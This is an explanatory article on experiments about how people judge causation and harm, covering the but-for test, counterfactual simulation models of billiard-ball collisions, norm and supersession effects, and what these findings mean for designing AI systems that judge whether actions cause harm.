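# How People Judge Causation and Harm: Experimental Findings and What They Mean for AI Evaluators

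## What do "cause" and "harm" mean in these experiments?

People make causal judgments when they decide what brought something about, such as why a bridge fell or whether a drug killed a patient. Psychologists study these judgments by giving people short stories or video clips and asking how much they agree that some person or event caused the outcome. Judgments of harm are closely related, because saying that someone was harmed usually means that something caused her life to go worse. Philosophers and lawyers debated both concepts long before anyone ran experiments on them, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Computer scientists took up the subject more recently because they now build AI systems that have to judge whether an action causes harm.

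### Causes in general and causes in a single case

"Smoking causes cancer" is a claim about kinds of event, and a study of many thousands of smokers can establish it. "His smoking caused his cancer" is about one man's habit and a particular tumour, and it needs different evidence. Philosophers call the general relation type causation and the single-case relation token, singular or actual causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates the difference with "Drowsy driving causes crashes" and "The drought caused the famine".

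Knowing that smoking causes cancer doesn't tell us whether it caused a particular smoker's cancer. A lifelong smoker who worked with asbestos for decades might have developed the same tumour even if he had never smoked. In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) give the example of David, who smoked for thirty years. They observe that when people are asked whether smoking caused his cancer, they start from what they know about smoking, and then morality, normality and intent also affect their answer. Nearly all the experiments on broken rules, blame and harm concern single cases like David's.

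### The but-for test

In the English-speaking world, lawyers' standard test for causation in a single case is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If it would not have, the act is a but-for cause.

Suppose Maya leaves the door of a shared freezer open overnight and the food thaws. If she had shut the door, the food would have stayed frozen. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some actual event had been different. Because it is true, leaving the door open is a but-for cause of the loss. Now suppose the power also failed that night for long enough to thaw the food by itself. The food would then have thawed even with the door shut, so leaving it open is no longer a but-for cause of the loss.

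The test is appealing because it depends on whether a person's act made a difference, which seems to be a large part of what people care about when they hold someone responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes four kinds of problems with it, two of which make it hard to apply. First, counterfactuals are hard to prove. In one American case, a crewman fell from a tug that had no life preserver and drowned, and the court had to guess whether anybody would have thrown one in time and far enough. Second, counterfactuals are vague, because we have to decide what would have happened in place of the act. In the imagined version of the night, Maya could have closed the freezer properly or never opened it.

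The other two kinds of trouble are worse, because they remain when every counterfactual is perfectly clear.

The but-for test counts far too many things as causes. When lightning sets a forest on fire, the oxygen in the air passes the test as easily as the lightning does, because the forest would not have burned without oxygen. The Encyclopedia gives the example of the defeat of the Spanish Armada, for which timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary. If absences can also be causes, then the failure of Martian spaceships to come to Spain's aid passes the test too.

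The but-for test also misses real causes. Suppose two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, meet and burn it down together. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so neither is a but-for cause. Courts reject the conclusion that neither fire caused the damage, and hold both people liable when each culpably set a fire sufficient for it. In a variant, one fire arrives first and destroys the house shortly before the other gets there. Again, neither fire is a but-for cause, although almost everyone thinks that the early fire did the damage and the late one did none.

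Legal theorists have tried several repairs. One counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary member of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Each of the two joined fires is a cause on this test because it belongs to such a set, along with air and dry timber. Another repair counts an event as a cause if, without it, the house would not have burned at exactly that time and in exactly that manner. That helps with the joined fires, but if the description of the outcome is detailed enough, nearly everything becomes a cause of nearly everything else. American tort law for a time used a looser test, whether the act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Encyclopedia calls that test circular and vague, and observes that it works on the two fires mainly by leaving the matter to intuition. All three repairs still allow oxygen to count as a cause of the fire.

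### Picking out "the" cause

When lightning starts a fire, people know that the fire also needed oxygen, but they say that the lightning was the cause. Psychologists call this causal selection, which means picking one or a few events as "the cause" from among the many that were needed. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) distinguishes it from causal inference, which means finding out how things depend on one another. In a study of causal selection, participants already know how the outcome came about, and their task is to rank the events that produced it.

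Philosophers have long disputed whether the ranking means anything. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint that the real cause is the whole collection of conditions, and that philosophy gives nobody the "right to give the name of cause" to a single condition and deny it to the others. Mill may be right about the metaphysics, but people still single out some conditions as causes, and they do so regularly enough for experimenters to measure.

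Most of the experiments involve two candidate events and one outcome. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, reuse an earlier story in which Suzy and Billy walk into a room at the same moment and a motion detector goes off. In one version, the detector responds only when two people are present. This is a both-needed case, called conjunctive in the technical literature, because the outcome occurs only if both events occur. In another version, one person is enough. This is an either-suffices, or disjunctive, case, with the same structure as the two fires. If an event is coded as 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, the outcome equals the smaller of the two values in a both-needed case and the larger in an either-suffices case.

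Under the but-for test, Suzy and Billy are both causes if the detector needs two people to go off, and neither is a cause if one person is enough. The test gives the same result for both people in each version, but participants often judge them differently. If Billy was not supposed to be in the room, that alone changes how much of a cause participants consider each person to be.

Billy violates a prescriptive norm, a rule about what should be done. Hitchcock and Knobe count moral rules, laws, institutional policies, and standards of proper functioning as prescriptive norms. An example of the last is the standard that a heart should pump blood. A statistical norm is what usually happens. Icard and colleagues give the example of winters in Oregon, which are mostly cloudy, so a sunny one would violate a statistical norm without breaking any rule.

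The two kinds of norm often agree, since people mostly do what they are supposed to do, but a story can describe an act that violates only one. Hitchcock and Knobe discuss a story set in a philosophy department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk and professors may not, though they regularly do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Smith has broken the policy but done what professors there usually do. Icard and colleagues treat both kinds of violation as lowering a single quality, an event's "normality", though they acknowledge that other researchers would explain the two separately.

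### Harm as a comparison

The usual starting point for defining harm is the counterfactual comparative account, which in effect applies the but-for test to a person's welfare. Under this account, an act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments that an evaluator could not tell apart by survival rates alone, although only one harms patients compared with no treatment. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80 patients in 100 live. Everyone who dies under the first treatment would have died without it, so it harms nobody. Of the 20 in 100 whom the second treatment kills,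 half would have recovered without treatment, so it harms 10 in 100.

Their formal measure follows the same reasoning. It subtracts a person's actual welfare from the welfare she would have had under some default action, counts any negative result as zero, and then averages over the uncertainty about the imagined alternative. The same injury can count as more or less harm depending on which default the analyst picks. For a drug, the default might be a placebo. For a negligent doctor, Richens and colleagues think the natural comparison is standard clinical practice.

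The two fires are also a problem for this account. If one arsonist had stayed at home, the other's fire would still have destroyed the house, so neither leaves the owner worse off than she would otherwise have been, and on a simple reading neither harms her. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, lists a related problem about backup harms among five serious objections, and argues that the account survives all of them if the comparison can vary with context. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead base harm on a formal definition of actual causation and compare the outcome with a default level of welfare, rather than asking only what would have happened otherwise. Whether ordinary people judge harm by the counterfactual comparison is a separate, empirical question.

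### How the experiments work

The most common method is the vignette, a written case of a paragraph or two. The experimenter writes several versions that differ in one detail and compares the ratings. To test the effect of the rule in the pen story, for instance, the experimenter changes the opening so that professors may take pens too, and changes as little else as possible. The control is never perfect. For example, a professor who ignores repeated e-mails may strike readers as selfish as well as disobedient, and the experimenter cannot tell from the ratings which of the two readers reacted to.

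Icard and colleagues' experiment on prescriptive norms is typical. They recruited 480 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each 25 cents for a minute or two of work. Each worker read one version of one of four stories and rated a sentence such as "Billy caused the motion detector to go off" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The workers then answered two questions to check that they had understood the rule and the mechanism, and the researchers dropped the 54 who got either wrong. In a companion experiment on statistical norms, they dropped 110 of 480, nearly a quarter. Dropping people who misread a story is reasonable, but the results then describe careful readers rather than everyone recruited.

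*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for asking participants how much they agree with a sentence instead of asking "How much of a cause was it?" The second question is odd English, and it suggests that causation comes in degrees, which some theories deny. On an agreement scale, participants who think of causation as all-or-nothing can choose one of the two ends.

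Video clips avoid a different weakness. A written vignette often states what would have happened otherwise ("the detector goes off only if two people are present"), so it cannot show whether people would work that out unprompted. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes experiments with animated billiard-like balls. Ball A strikes ball B, B rolls through a gate or misses it, and participants have to judge for themselves where B was heading before the collision. On a scale from 0 to 100, one group rates whether A caused B to go through the gate, and a separate group rates whether B would have missed it without A.

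Icard and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees one version of a case. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several. Morris and colleagues mixed the two. Their participants read about a man who wins a dollar if he draws the right colour of ball from each of two boxes, and each rated the case five times, with odds drawn at random from a hundred combinations. Repeated ratings are efficient because each person's ratings can be compared with one another. But they also let participants see what the experimenter is varying, and participants may then answer by a principle they would never have applied to a single case. Between-subjects designs avoid this problem but need more participants, because people may use the rating scale differently, with one giving a 5 where another would give a 6.

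Researchers often measure the size of a difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within each group (the standard deviation). In Icard and colleagues' both-needed stories about rules, Billy's average rating was 5.61 when he broke a rule and 3.37 when he did not, a gap of 2.24 points. The standard deviations were 1.79 and 2.11, which combine to about 1.96. Dividing 2.24 by 1.96 gives a d of about 1.1.

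By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so this is a large effect. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the rule-breaking version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version roughly four times out of five. Readers of the same story still disagreed a good deal, since their ratings had a spread of about two points on a scale from 1 to 7. Statistical significance concerns whether chance could easily have produced the gap, not how large it is, and with thousands of ratings even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Values of d from within-subjects studies also need care, because some researchers divide by the spread in how much each person's ratings changed, which can make the same gap look much larger.

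### What an AI evaluator has to decide

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges or forecasts whether an action, often another AI's, causes harm. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, includes an evaluator that reads the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the agent's proposed next step, and labels the step allowed, unrelated or unsafe before it runs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes another, which would estimate the probability that an action leads to harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The designers of such a system have to decide what "leads to harm" means, because different definitions give different answers in real cases. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) measures how much releasing an answer raises the log-odds of harm (a rescaled probability)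 compared with withholding it. An answer that contributes to a harm that was equally likely without it scores zero, much as each of the two fires fails the but-for test. A designer who prefers a causal definition, like the one *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) presents alongside a counterfactual one, could count the same contribution as harmful. The difficulty remains if the choice is left to the model's judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists several factors that bear on a potential harm, including the counterfactual impact of Claude's action, whether Claude is the proximate cause, and how responsible Claude is. These factors can conflict, since someone who lights one of two sufficient fires has considerable responsibility but no counterfactual impact.

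## Do people judge causes by imagining what would have happened?

People may apply something like the lawyer's but-for test without being asked. Someone who says that ice caused a crash may have pictured the same car on a dry road. In *The simulation heuristic*, a 1982 chapter, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people answer many questions about what might have been by running the situation forward in their minds and noticing how easily it turns out differently. In one of their examples, two travellers reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his left only five minutes ago. Nearly everyone expects the second man to be more upset. Both missed their flights, but it is easier to imagine the second man catching his.

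*A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) predicts how strongly people will rate a particular cause, which Kahneman and Tversky did not try to do. It covers collisions between balls, where a computer can work out what would have happened.

### How the model works

Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B then rolls through a gate. To judge whether A caused B to go through, the model takes four steps:

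1. Build a mental model of the scene. The computer version uses a physics engine, the kind of program that makes objects move realistically in video games.
2. Remove ball A and leave everything else as it was.
3. Replay the scene. Nobody can be sure where B would have gone, so the program turns B's direction by a small random angle at each time step, starting from the moment when the balls would have collided.
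4. Compare the result with what actually happened. The program repeats the replay many times and counts how often the outcome is different.

In an example that Gerstenberg gives, B misses the gate in three replays out of four, so the model is 75% certain that A caused B to go through. The formula is:

P_W(C → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C))

Here C is the candidate cause, e is what happened, and e′ is the outcome of the replay without C. S is the full record of the scene, including the walls, the gate and the path of every ball. The formula gives the observer's probability that the outcome would have been different without C. Gerstenberg and colleagues call this "whether-causation" because it concerns whether the outcome happened at all. It is the but-for test with a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

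The model assumes that people already know roughly how balls move and doesn't explain how they learned this. It also doesn't explain most of causal selection. It predicts how people will rate a ball the experimenter asks about, but not why people explaining a fire mention the lightning and leave out the oxygen.

### The same collision with a different verdict

In a preliminary study, 41 people gave causal ratings and another 41 gave counterfactual ones. Across 18 clips, the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of .96, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The model predicts this, but it is weak evidence that people judge causes by imagining what would have happened. The collisions differed from clip to clip, so viewers might have been responding to the angles and speeds they saw.

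Philosophers who hold process theories of causation think that a cause is connected to its effect by a continuous physical process that passes on something such as force, and that what would have happened otherwise is irrelevant. The psychologist Phillip Wolff's force dynamics model (2007) applies this idea to how people choose causal words. For example, if a toy boat in a pool is heading away from a cone and fans at the side push it round until it hits the cone, the fans "caused" it to hit the cone. If the boat was already heading for the cone and the fans blew from behind, they "enabled" it to hit the cone. The model defines such words without referring to anything that did not happen, and Wolff found that people's choices among them closely followed the arrangement of forces.

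Gerstenberg and colleagues designed their first main experiment to separate the two views. They made pairs of clips in which A and B move and collide in exactly the same way, but what would have happened to B without A differs. In some pairs, they moved a brick that neither ball touches. In one clip, B misses the gate after the collision, but the brick would have blocked it even without A. In the matching clip, the brick is out of the way, and B would have gone in without A. Other pairs used a teleport that would have carried B to the gate if it was switched on, so the researchers could change what would have happened by switching it off, without moving any object.

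The ratings changed a great deal, and Gerstenberg's talk *Understanding "why"* gives averages for two of the pairs. In the first, the average rating for "prevented" was 89.7 out of 100 when B would otherwise have gone in, and 9 when it would have missed anyway. In the second, B did go through the gate, and the average for "caused" was 86.7 when B would otherwise have missed and 18.6 when it would have gone in regardless. A model based only on forces has to give both clips in a pair the same rating. Adding the brick to the model wouldn't help, because the brick exerts no force on anything in the clip and matters only because of what it would have done.

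The experiment had 82 participants, and each gave both counterfactual and causal judgments about 18 clips. Half of them answered the counterfactual questions first, and after each answer they watched the clip again with A removed. The two kinds of rating correlated at .99 in this group and at .92 in the group that gave causal ratings first. The .92 is the better guide to what people do unprompted, since the other group had just practised the comparison the model describes. The unprompted group also gave A somewhat more credit in a few clips where B would have gone in anyway, which suggests that the collision itself influenced their ratings.

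The random nudges in the replay brought the program's predictions of where B would have gone closer to viewers' answers. With a typical turn of 0.9 degrees per time step, the correlation was .96. With perfectly accurate physics it was .86, because the program then predicted a definite outcome even for near misses, where people were unsure. How narrowly B actually went in or missed had little or no effect on the causal ratings.

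Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. As Gerstenberg and colleagues recount, Shultz (1982) tested adults and children from several cultures and concluded that a plausible mechanism mattered to them much more than whether the effect depended on the cause. Chang (2009) found nearly the reverse with a toy train that knocks down a house of cards. In some versions a person pushed the train, and in others she opened a barrier for a train already moving. Participants rated the two actions alike, although only the push transmits any force. They gave lower ratings when a second train was coming from the other side and would have knocked the cards down anyway.

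### Do people actually run the simulation?

Two sets of ratings can agree closely even if people do not base one on the other. In 2017, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues sought more direct evidence in *Eye-tracking causality* by recording where people looked during the clips. They analysed data from 30 viewers, ten for each of three questions. One group was asked, without counterfactual language, whether A had caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so. Another judged whether B would have gone through without A. The third judged only the actual outcome, such as whether B had gone through the middle of the gate.

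The researchers measured how many saccades, the quick jumps eyes make between points, landed near the path B would have taken if A had not been there. These made up 23% of saccades in the group asked the causal question and 22% in the group asked the counterfactual question, but only 6% in the group that judged the outcome. People asked the causal question looked along the imagined path more often when it was hard to tell whether B would have gone in. The more a person looked there, the better the model fitted that person's ratings (a correlation of .79), though this last result comes from only ten people.

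Gerstenberg and colleagues counted only saccades made before the balls collided, because afterwards A often travelled along the path that B would have taken, and a look at A could be mistaken for a look at the imagined B. This means the viewers were looking at where B was about to go. They acknowledge this but still regard the looks as counterfactual simulation. A sceptic could reply that the viewers were only predicting where B would go.

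Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2024) had people play a virtual ball-shooting game and then stare at a blank screen while imagining a shot as it had happened or as it could have happened. Their eye movements matched the events they were imagining, so eye movements can track imagined events even without anything to look at.

The other question is whether prediction alone could produce the causal judgments. Gerstenberg (2022), in *What would have happened?*, distinguishes hypothetical questions from counterfactual ones. A hypothetical question is about a possible future, such as whether B would go through the gate if A weren't there. A counterfactual question is about the past, such as whether B would have gone through if A hadn't been there. In most collision clips, the two have the same answer. Gerstenberg added a block in front of the gate, and the block sometimes moved during the clip.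 The answers can then differ, because someone predicting B's path at the start doesn't know what the block will do, but someone looking back has seen it.

In the first experiment, 50 people answered the hypothetical question and 60 the counterfactual one, and the two groups' answers differed, as intended. Another 67 people then judged whether A had caused the outcome. Their average ratings had a correlation of .99 with the counterfactual answers and only .24 with the hypothetical ones. Neither figure is precise, because there were only eight clips, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the small number of clips. Even if people begin by predicting where B will go, they use what happens afterwards to revise their view of where it would have gone, and their causal judgments follow the revised view.

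People sometimes seem to see a cause at once, without working anything out. In an experiment by Wolff and Shepard (2013), viewers saw an animation of a person hitting a fire hydrant at the moment when the lights of a town went out. Almost all of them said they had felt for a moment that the blow caused the blackout, and most then concluded that it had not. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that such impressions may rest on a very short simulation. When a moving ball hits a still one, for instance, the viewer has just seen the second ball stay still when nothing was touching it. The rating experiments do not test this possibility, because they concern considered judgments, which people make after watching a clip two or three times.

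### When removing the cause changes nothing

The two joined fires are a problem for this model, as they are for the lawyers' test, because removing either one would not have saved the house. The psychologist David Mandel (2003) found a broader mismatch between causal and counterfactual judgments in experiments with written stories. Participants picked events that were necessary for an outcome when he asked what would have had to be different to undo it, but events that were sufficient for it in the circumstances when he asked for its cause. By this pattern, a person asked how the house might have survived could mention the dry summer and still name the fires as the cause. Some researchers took such results to show that causal judgment does not depend on counterfactuals.

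Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that people consider several counterfactuals, not just the one in which the candidate cause is removed. Their full model first checks whether the candidate made any difference to the outcome, including exactly when and where it happened. This resembles the legal fix of describing the damage in minute detail, but the model uses it only to screen candidates. It then scores those that pass in four ways.

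Whether-causation, defined above, is the first. For how-causation, the model shifts the candidate slightly instead of removing it, and checks whether the exact time or place of the outcome changes. A ball either passes this test or fails it. For sufficient-causation, the model takes away every other candidate and then asks whether this one would have made the difference by itself. For robust-causation, it moves the other candidates a little and asks whether this one would still have mattered. Writing \C for all the candidates except C, the last two are:

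P_S(C → e) = P_W(C → e | remove(\C))

P_R(C → e) = P_W(C → e | change(\C))

The predicted rating is a baseline plus a weighted sum of the four scores, with weights fitted to people's answers. If the candidate fails the entry test, the predicted rating is just the baseline.

The second main experiment used 32 clips with two candidate balls, A and B, and a target ball, E. Eighty people judged whether E would have gone through the gate without one of the candidates, and another 41 rated how responsible each candidate was for what happened to E. The answers were very similar in a replication that used the words "caused" and "prevented". Several clips recreate puzzles philosophers had long argued about. The table gives the model's scores for five of them, where "yes" means a probability above one half.

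| Case | Ball | Whether | How | Sufficient | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: one ball hits a second, which knocks E in | First ball | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| | Second ball | No | Yes | No | Lower on average, but still fairly high |
| Double prevention: one ball knocks away another that would have blocked E | The ball that clears the way | Yes | No | No | Split, with some near zero and some high |
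| Both-needed: two balls hit E together and neither would have been enough | Either ball | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly around 50 or 100 |
| Either-suffices: two balls hit E together and each would have been enough | Either ball | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly around 50 or 100 |
| Preemption: one ball knocks E in just before another would have | Early ball | No | Yes | Yes | Close to the maximum |
| | Late ball | No | No | No | Zero |

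With whether-causation alone, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at .61. Adding how-causation raised the correlation to .82, and adding sufficiency raised it to .87. Sufficiency lets the model handle cases like the joined fires. Without it, the fitted weights predict a rating of about 76 for each ball in the both-needed case and about 46 in the either-suffices case, while people rated the two cases similarly. With sufficiency included, the predictions are about 65 and 68. This is also a fair answer to Mandel, because the model defines sufficiency using a counterfactual in which the other candidate causes are absent. The researchers did not test robustness, because in these clips it was almost indistinguishable from whether-causation (a correlation of .93).

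How-causation gives less support to the idea that people judge causes by imagining what would have happened. It picks out the balls that pass force to the target, directly or through another ball. The researchers also built a rival model from ten features of what actually happened, based on a list of clues to causation by White (2014). One of these features, the transfer of force, is identical to the how-test, as the researchers point out. It accounted for most of the rival model's success, and that model reached a correlation of .77. A process theorist could therefore also claim a good part of the full model's success, but could not easily explain the contribution of the other two tests or the result with the matched clips.

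People also disagreed more than the fit to average ratings suggests. The full model's correlation with a typical individual's ratings was .64, though it was still the best version for 39 of the 41 people. Some gave most weight to the transfer of force, while others cared more about whether the outcome would have happened anyway and whether the ball was enough by itself. The double-prevention clip divides them most clearly, because the ball that clears the way never sends force to E.

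The model fails on preemption, the case of the early fire and the late one. Nearly everyone rated the ball that arrived first close to the maximum and the late ball zero, with far less disagreement than in the other cases. The model rates the late ball correctly, but with the fitted weights it gives the early ball only about 75, because E would have gone in without it.

Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that when people imagine what would have happened, they may leave out backup causes, like the late ball, and keep potential obstacles, like the brick. Without the late ball, the early ball becomes necessary and its score rises. The suggestion would also fit the matched clips, where people clearly kept the brick in mind. But neither the late ball nor the brick did anything, and nothing in the model explains why people would treat them differently. The researchers say that the problem needs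 more work. Process theories can easily explain why people see the early ball as the cause, because only the early ball touches E. The most reasonable reading of the evidence is that people consider both the actual process and the imagined alternative, and that no one yet has a good account of when the actual process outweighs the alternative.

### Towers and decisions

Colliding balls are easy to model this way because the physics is simple and everything is visible. *Mental Jenga* (Zhou, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of model on scenes in which nothing happens. Participants saw pictures of blocks stacked on a table and judged how responsible one block was for the others staying there. The model removes that block, runs a noisy simulation, and records which other blocks fall. Other participants predicted what would fall if someone took the block away. Across three experiments,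 a block received higher responsibility ratings when people expected more of the others to fall without it. A model based on visible features, such as the tower's height and the block's position, predicted the ratings less well.

This result is also hard for force-based accounts to explain, but for a different reason than the matched clips. Forces act within a standing tower, but no force passes from a cause to an effect as it does in a collision. The result does not fully show how people understand support, however, because Zhou and colleagues asked about responsibility, and they treat preventing a fall as only one part of what support means. For example, one block may stop another from falling while standing beside it, but few people would say that it supports the other.

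*That was close!* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2022) replaces the balls with a player who chooses one of two paths across a grid and wins by reaching a star within ten steps. Doors on the paths open and close at random, and the paths look equally good when the player chooses. The simulation uses a model of how a person acts instead of a physics engine. It replays the game on the other path with the door changes that actually occurred, assuming that the player takes the shortest route to the star but sometimes stalls.

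One group of 50 people predicted whether the player would win on a given path. A second group of 50 judged afterwards whether the player would have won on the other path, and a third group of 50 judged whether the player had won or lost because of the path taken. These causal ratings correlated at .96 with the judgments about the other path and at .21 with the predictions, much as in Gerstenberg's experiments with the moving block.

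A simpler alternative model also did well here. It used only the outcome and the final positions of the doors, and its predictions had a correlation of .90 with the causal ratings. Its average error was smaller than that of the counterfactual answers, but it had an advantage because Wu and colleagues fitted its seven parameters to the causal ratings, while they took the counterfactual answers directly from other participants. The stronger evidence against it comes from three games that end with the same doors open and the same result. The door on the other path opened only at the last step in one game, and earlier in the other two. The model has to predict the same rating for all three, but participants rated them differently. Still, in a setting this simple, someone could give mostly sensible answers by looking only at the final screen.

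When either path would have led to the same result, people also gave the player's chosen path more causal weight than the counterfactual answers implied. Some participants credited the outcome to the player's choice in every game. They may have taken "because" more loosely than the researchers intended, or they may have thought that a choice contributes to an outcome even when it doesn't change it.

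It is also less obvious what to imagine when the cause is a person rather than a ball, which can simply be removed from the scene. For a player who has lost, one could imagine that she took the other path or was never there. For a careless driver, one could imagine a reasonable person driving instead. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only two paths. The 2021 model has no rule for choosing among such alternatives, and it leaves out expectations about what people normally do or ought to do. It explained the ratings without these expectations, perhaps because a ball in the clips was equally likely to cause the outcome, prevent it or make no difference.

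## How do broken norms and rare events change what people call the cause?

Norms have a large effect on causal ratings when a story is about people. In the standard example, introduced by Knobe and Fraser in *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (2008), Professor Smith and an administrative assistant each take one of the receptionist's pens. Both acts were but-for causes of the shortage that followed, but only Smith broke the department's policy. *Cause and Norm* reports that, on a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 5.2 with "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 with "The administrative assistant caused the problem."

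Each participant rated only one of the two sentences, so those who rejected the claim about the assistant did so without being asked about the professor. *Causal Stories*, a collection of such vignettes with people's answers, includes the same case, and most people there also answered that the assistant did not cause the problem.

The pen case compares two different people, so readers' views about professors may affect their answers. Icard and colleagues ran a cleaner test in the both-needed stories described earlier, changing the rule but keeping the person the same. Billy's average rating was more than two points higher when he broke a rule. This is an example of the norm effect, in which people judge an agent or event more causal when it breaks a norm than when it doesn't.

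In *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues found that a broken norm affected causal ratings even when the question allowed for several causes. They were careful about wording because "Smith caused the problem" can sound like "Smith was the cause", which invites people to pick one culprit. They told 587 people about two drivers who collide at a junction, Greta on a green light and Rachel on a red one. Participants then rated whether something one driver did was "one of the causes" of the collision. Ratings averaged 5.96 for Rachel and 3.30 for Greta. A third of the participants had also read that the collision had many causes, and another third had read this and a reminder that it would not have happened if, for example, Greta hadn't driven into the junction. Neither addition made a detectable difference.

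About 38% of participants agreed at least slightly that Greta was one of the causes, so they seem to judge roughly as Mill would have wanted. In the story, Rachel also wasn't paying attention, so some of the gap may reflect her carelessness rather than the red light.

Hitchcock and Knobe explain the norm effect by which counterfactuals people consider, since many are true of any accident and people consider only a few. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about Mr Jones, who dies when a truck runs a red light and hits his car on his way home. Some read that he had left work early that day, and others that he had taken an unusual route. Asked to complete the family's "if only" thoughts, the first group tended to wish that he had left at his regular time, and the second that he had taken his regular route. People mentally replace the abnormal event with a normal one,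 and seldom do the reverse. On this account, readers of the pen story readily imagine the professor leaving the pens alone, but may never imagine the assistant doing the same. They see that the problem disappears without the professor's action, so they call him the cause.

### How one person's violation affects another's rating

In *Carter v. Towne*, an 1870 American case, a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could find it, and the child found it and was hurt. The court held that the seller was not the cause of the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Causal superseding*, asked whether ordinary people reason the same way. They were looking for supersession, in which one party's norm violation makes people rate the other party as less of a cause.

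Their explanation extends the one above. Selling the gunpowder was enough to cause the injury only because the women hid it badly. Because that was negligent, people readily imagine the women hiding it well, in which case the sale leads to no injury. The sale then seems less like the kind of act that causes injuries and more like one that happened to cause this injury. If the women had done nothing wrong, people would be less likely to imagine them acting differently, and the sale would seem enough to cause the injury in every scenario worth considering.

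In four experiments, Kominsky and colleagues kept one person or event the same and varied whether the other was normal or abnormal. The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 7, of the person or event that stayed the same.

| Story | Structure | Other party or event normal | Other party or event abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue buys one bookend of a pair; Bill buys or steals the other | Both-needed | 4.40 | 3.37 |
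| Suzy logs in to a computer; Billy does too, with or without permission | Both-needed | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Suzy walks into a room; Billy does too, with or without permission | Both-needed | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| The same | Either-suffices | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| A coin lands heads; a likely or unlikely dice roll succeeds | Both-needed | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| The same | Either-suffices | 4.27 | 4.46 |

The bookend experiment showed supersession, but it had only 60 participants and a flaw. People thought owning the pair was much worse when Bill had stolen his half, so they may simply have been reluctant to connect Sue with a bad outcome. The second experiment, with 120 people, addressed this by varying the outcome separately. When Billy and Suzy logged in at the same moment, the computer deleted either important customer e-mails or e-mails carrying dangerous viruses. Suzy always followed the rules, but when Billy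 broke them, her rating fell from 4.27 to 2.90 even when the result was good. The fall was somewhat larger when the result was bad, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

A tempting explanation is that there is only so much causation to go round, so that whatever Billy gains Suzy must lose. The either-suffices versions count against it. If one person is enough to set off the motion detector, Suzy would have set it off whether or not Billy obeyed, and her rating barely moved. The explanation based on sufficiency predicts this, and a fixed stock of causation doesn't. The dice version of this test had only about fifty participants, too few to rule out a small effect, but the motion-detector version had 120 and the difference was less than a tenth of a point. (The researchers did not ask about Billy himself here. In either-suffices cases people sometimes judge an abnormal event less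 causal than a normal one, a pattern called deflation.)

In the coin and dice experiment, nobody does anything wrong. Alex wins if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number. The dice were almost certain to succeed when that number was 2, but he needed a double six when it was 11. People agreed much less that he won "because of the coin flip" when he had needed the double six. This was the largest supersession effect of the four experiments (d = 1.7). An unlikely event can therefore make people see another event as less of a cause, just as a forbidden act can.

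### Wires, machines and balls

If these effects depended on disapproval, they should disappear when there is nobody to disapprove of. Hitchcock and Knobe tested part of this with a questionnaire that 3,422 people answered, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had philosophy doctorates. In one story, a doctor approves a drug against hospital policy, a pharmacist gives the other required signature, and the patient recovers. Clarke and colleagues report that people favoured the rule-breaking act as the cause even though the outcome was good.

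The same paper also gives ratings for a story about a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire isn't. One day both wires touch it, and the machine short-circuits. People agreed that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit (4.9) and disagreed that the black wire's did (2.7), nearly the same gap as between the professor and the assistant.

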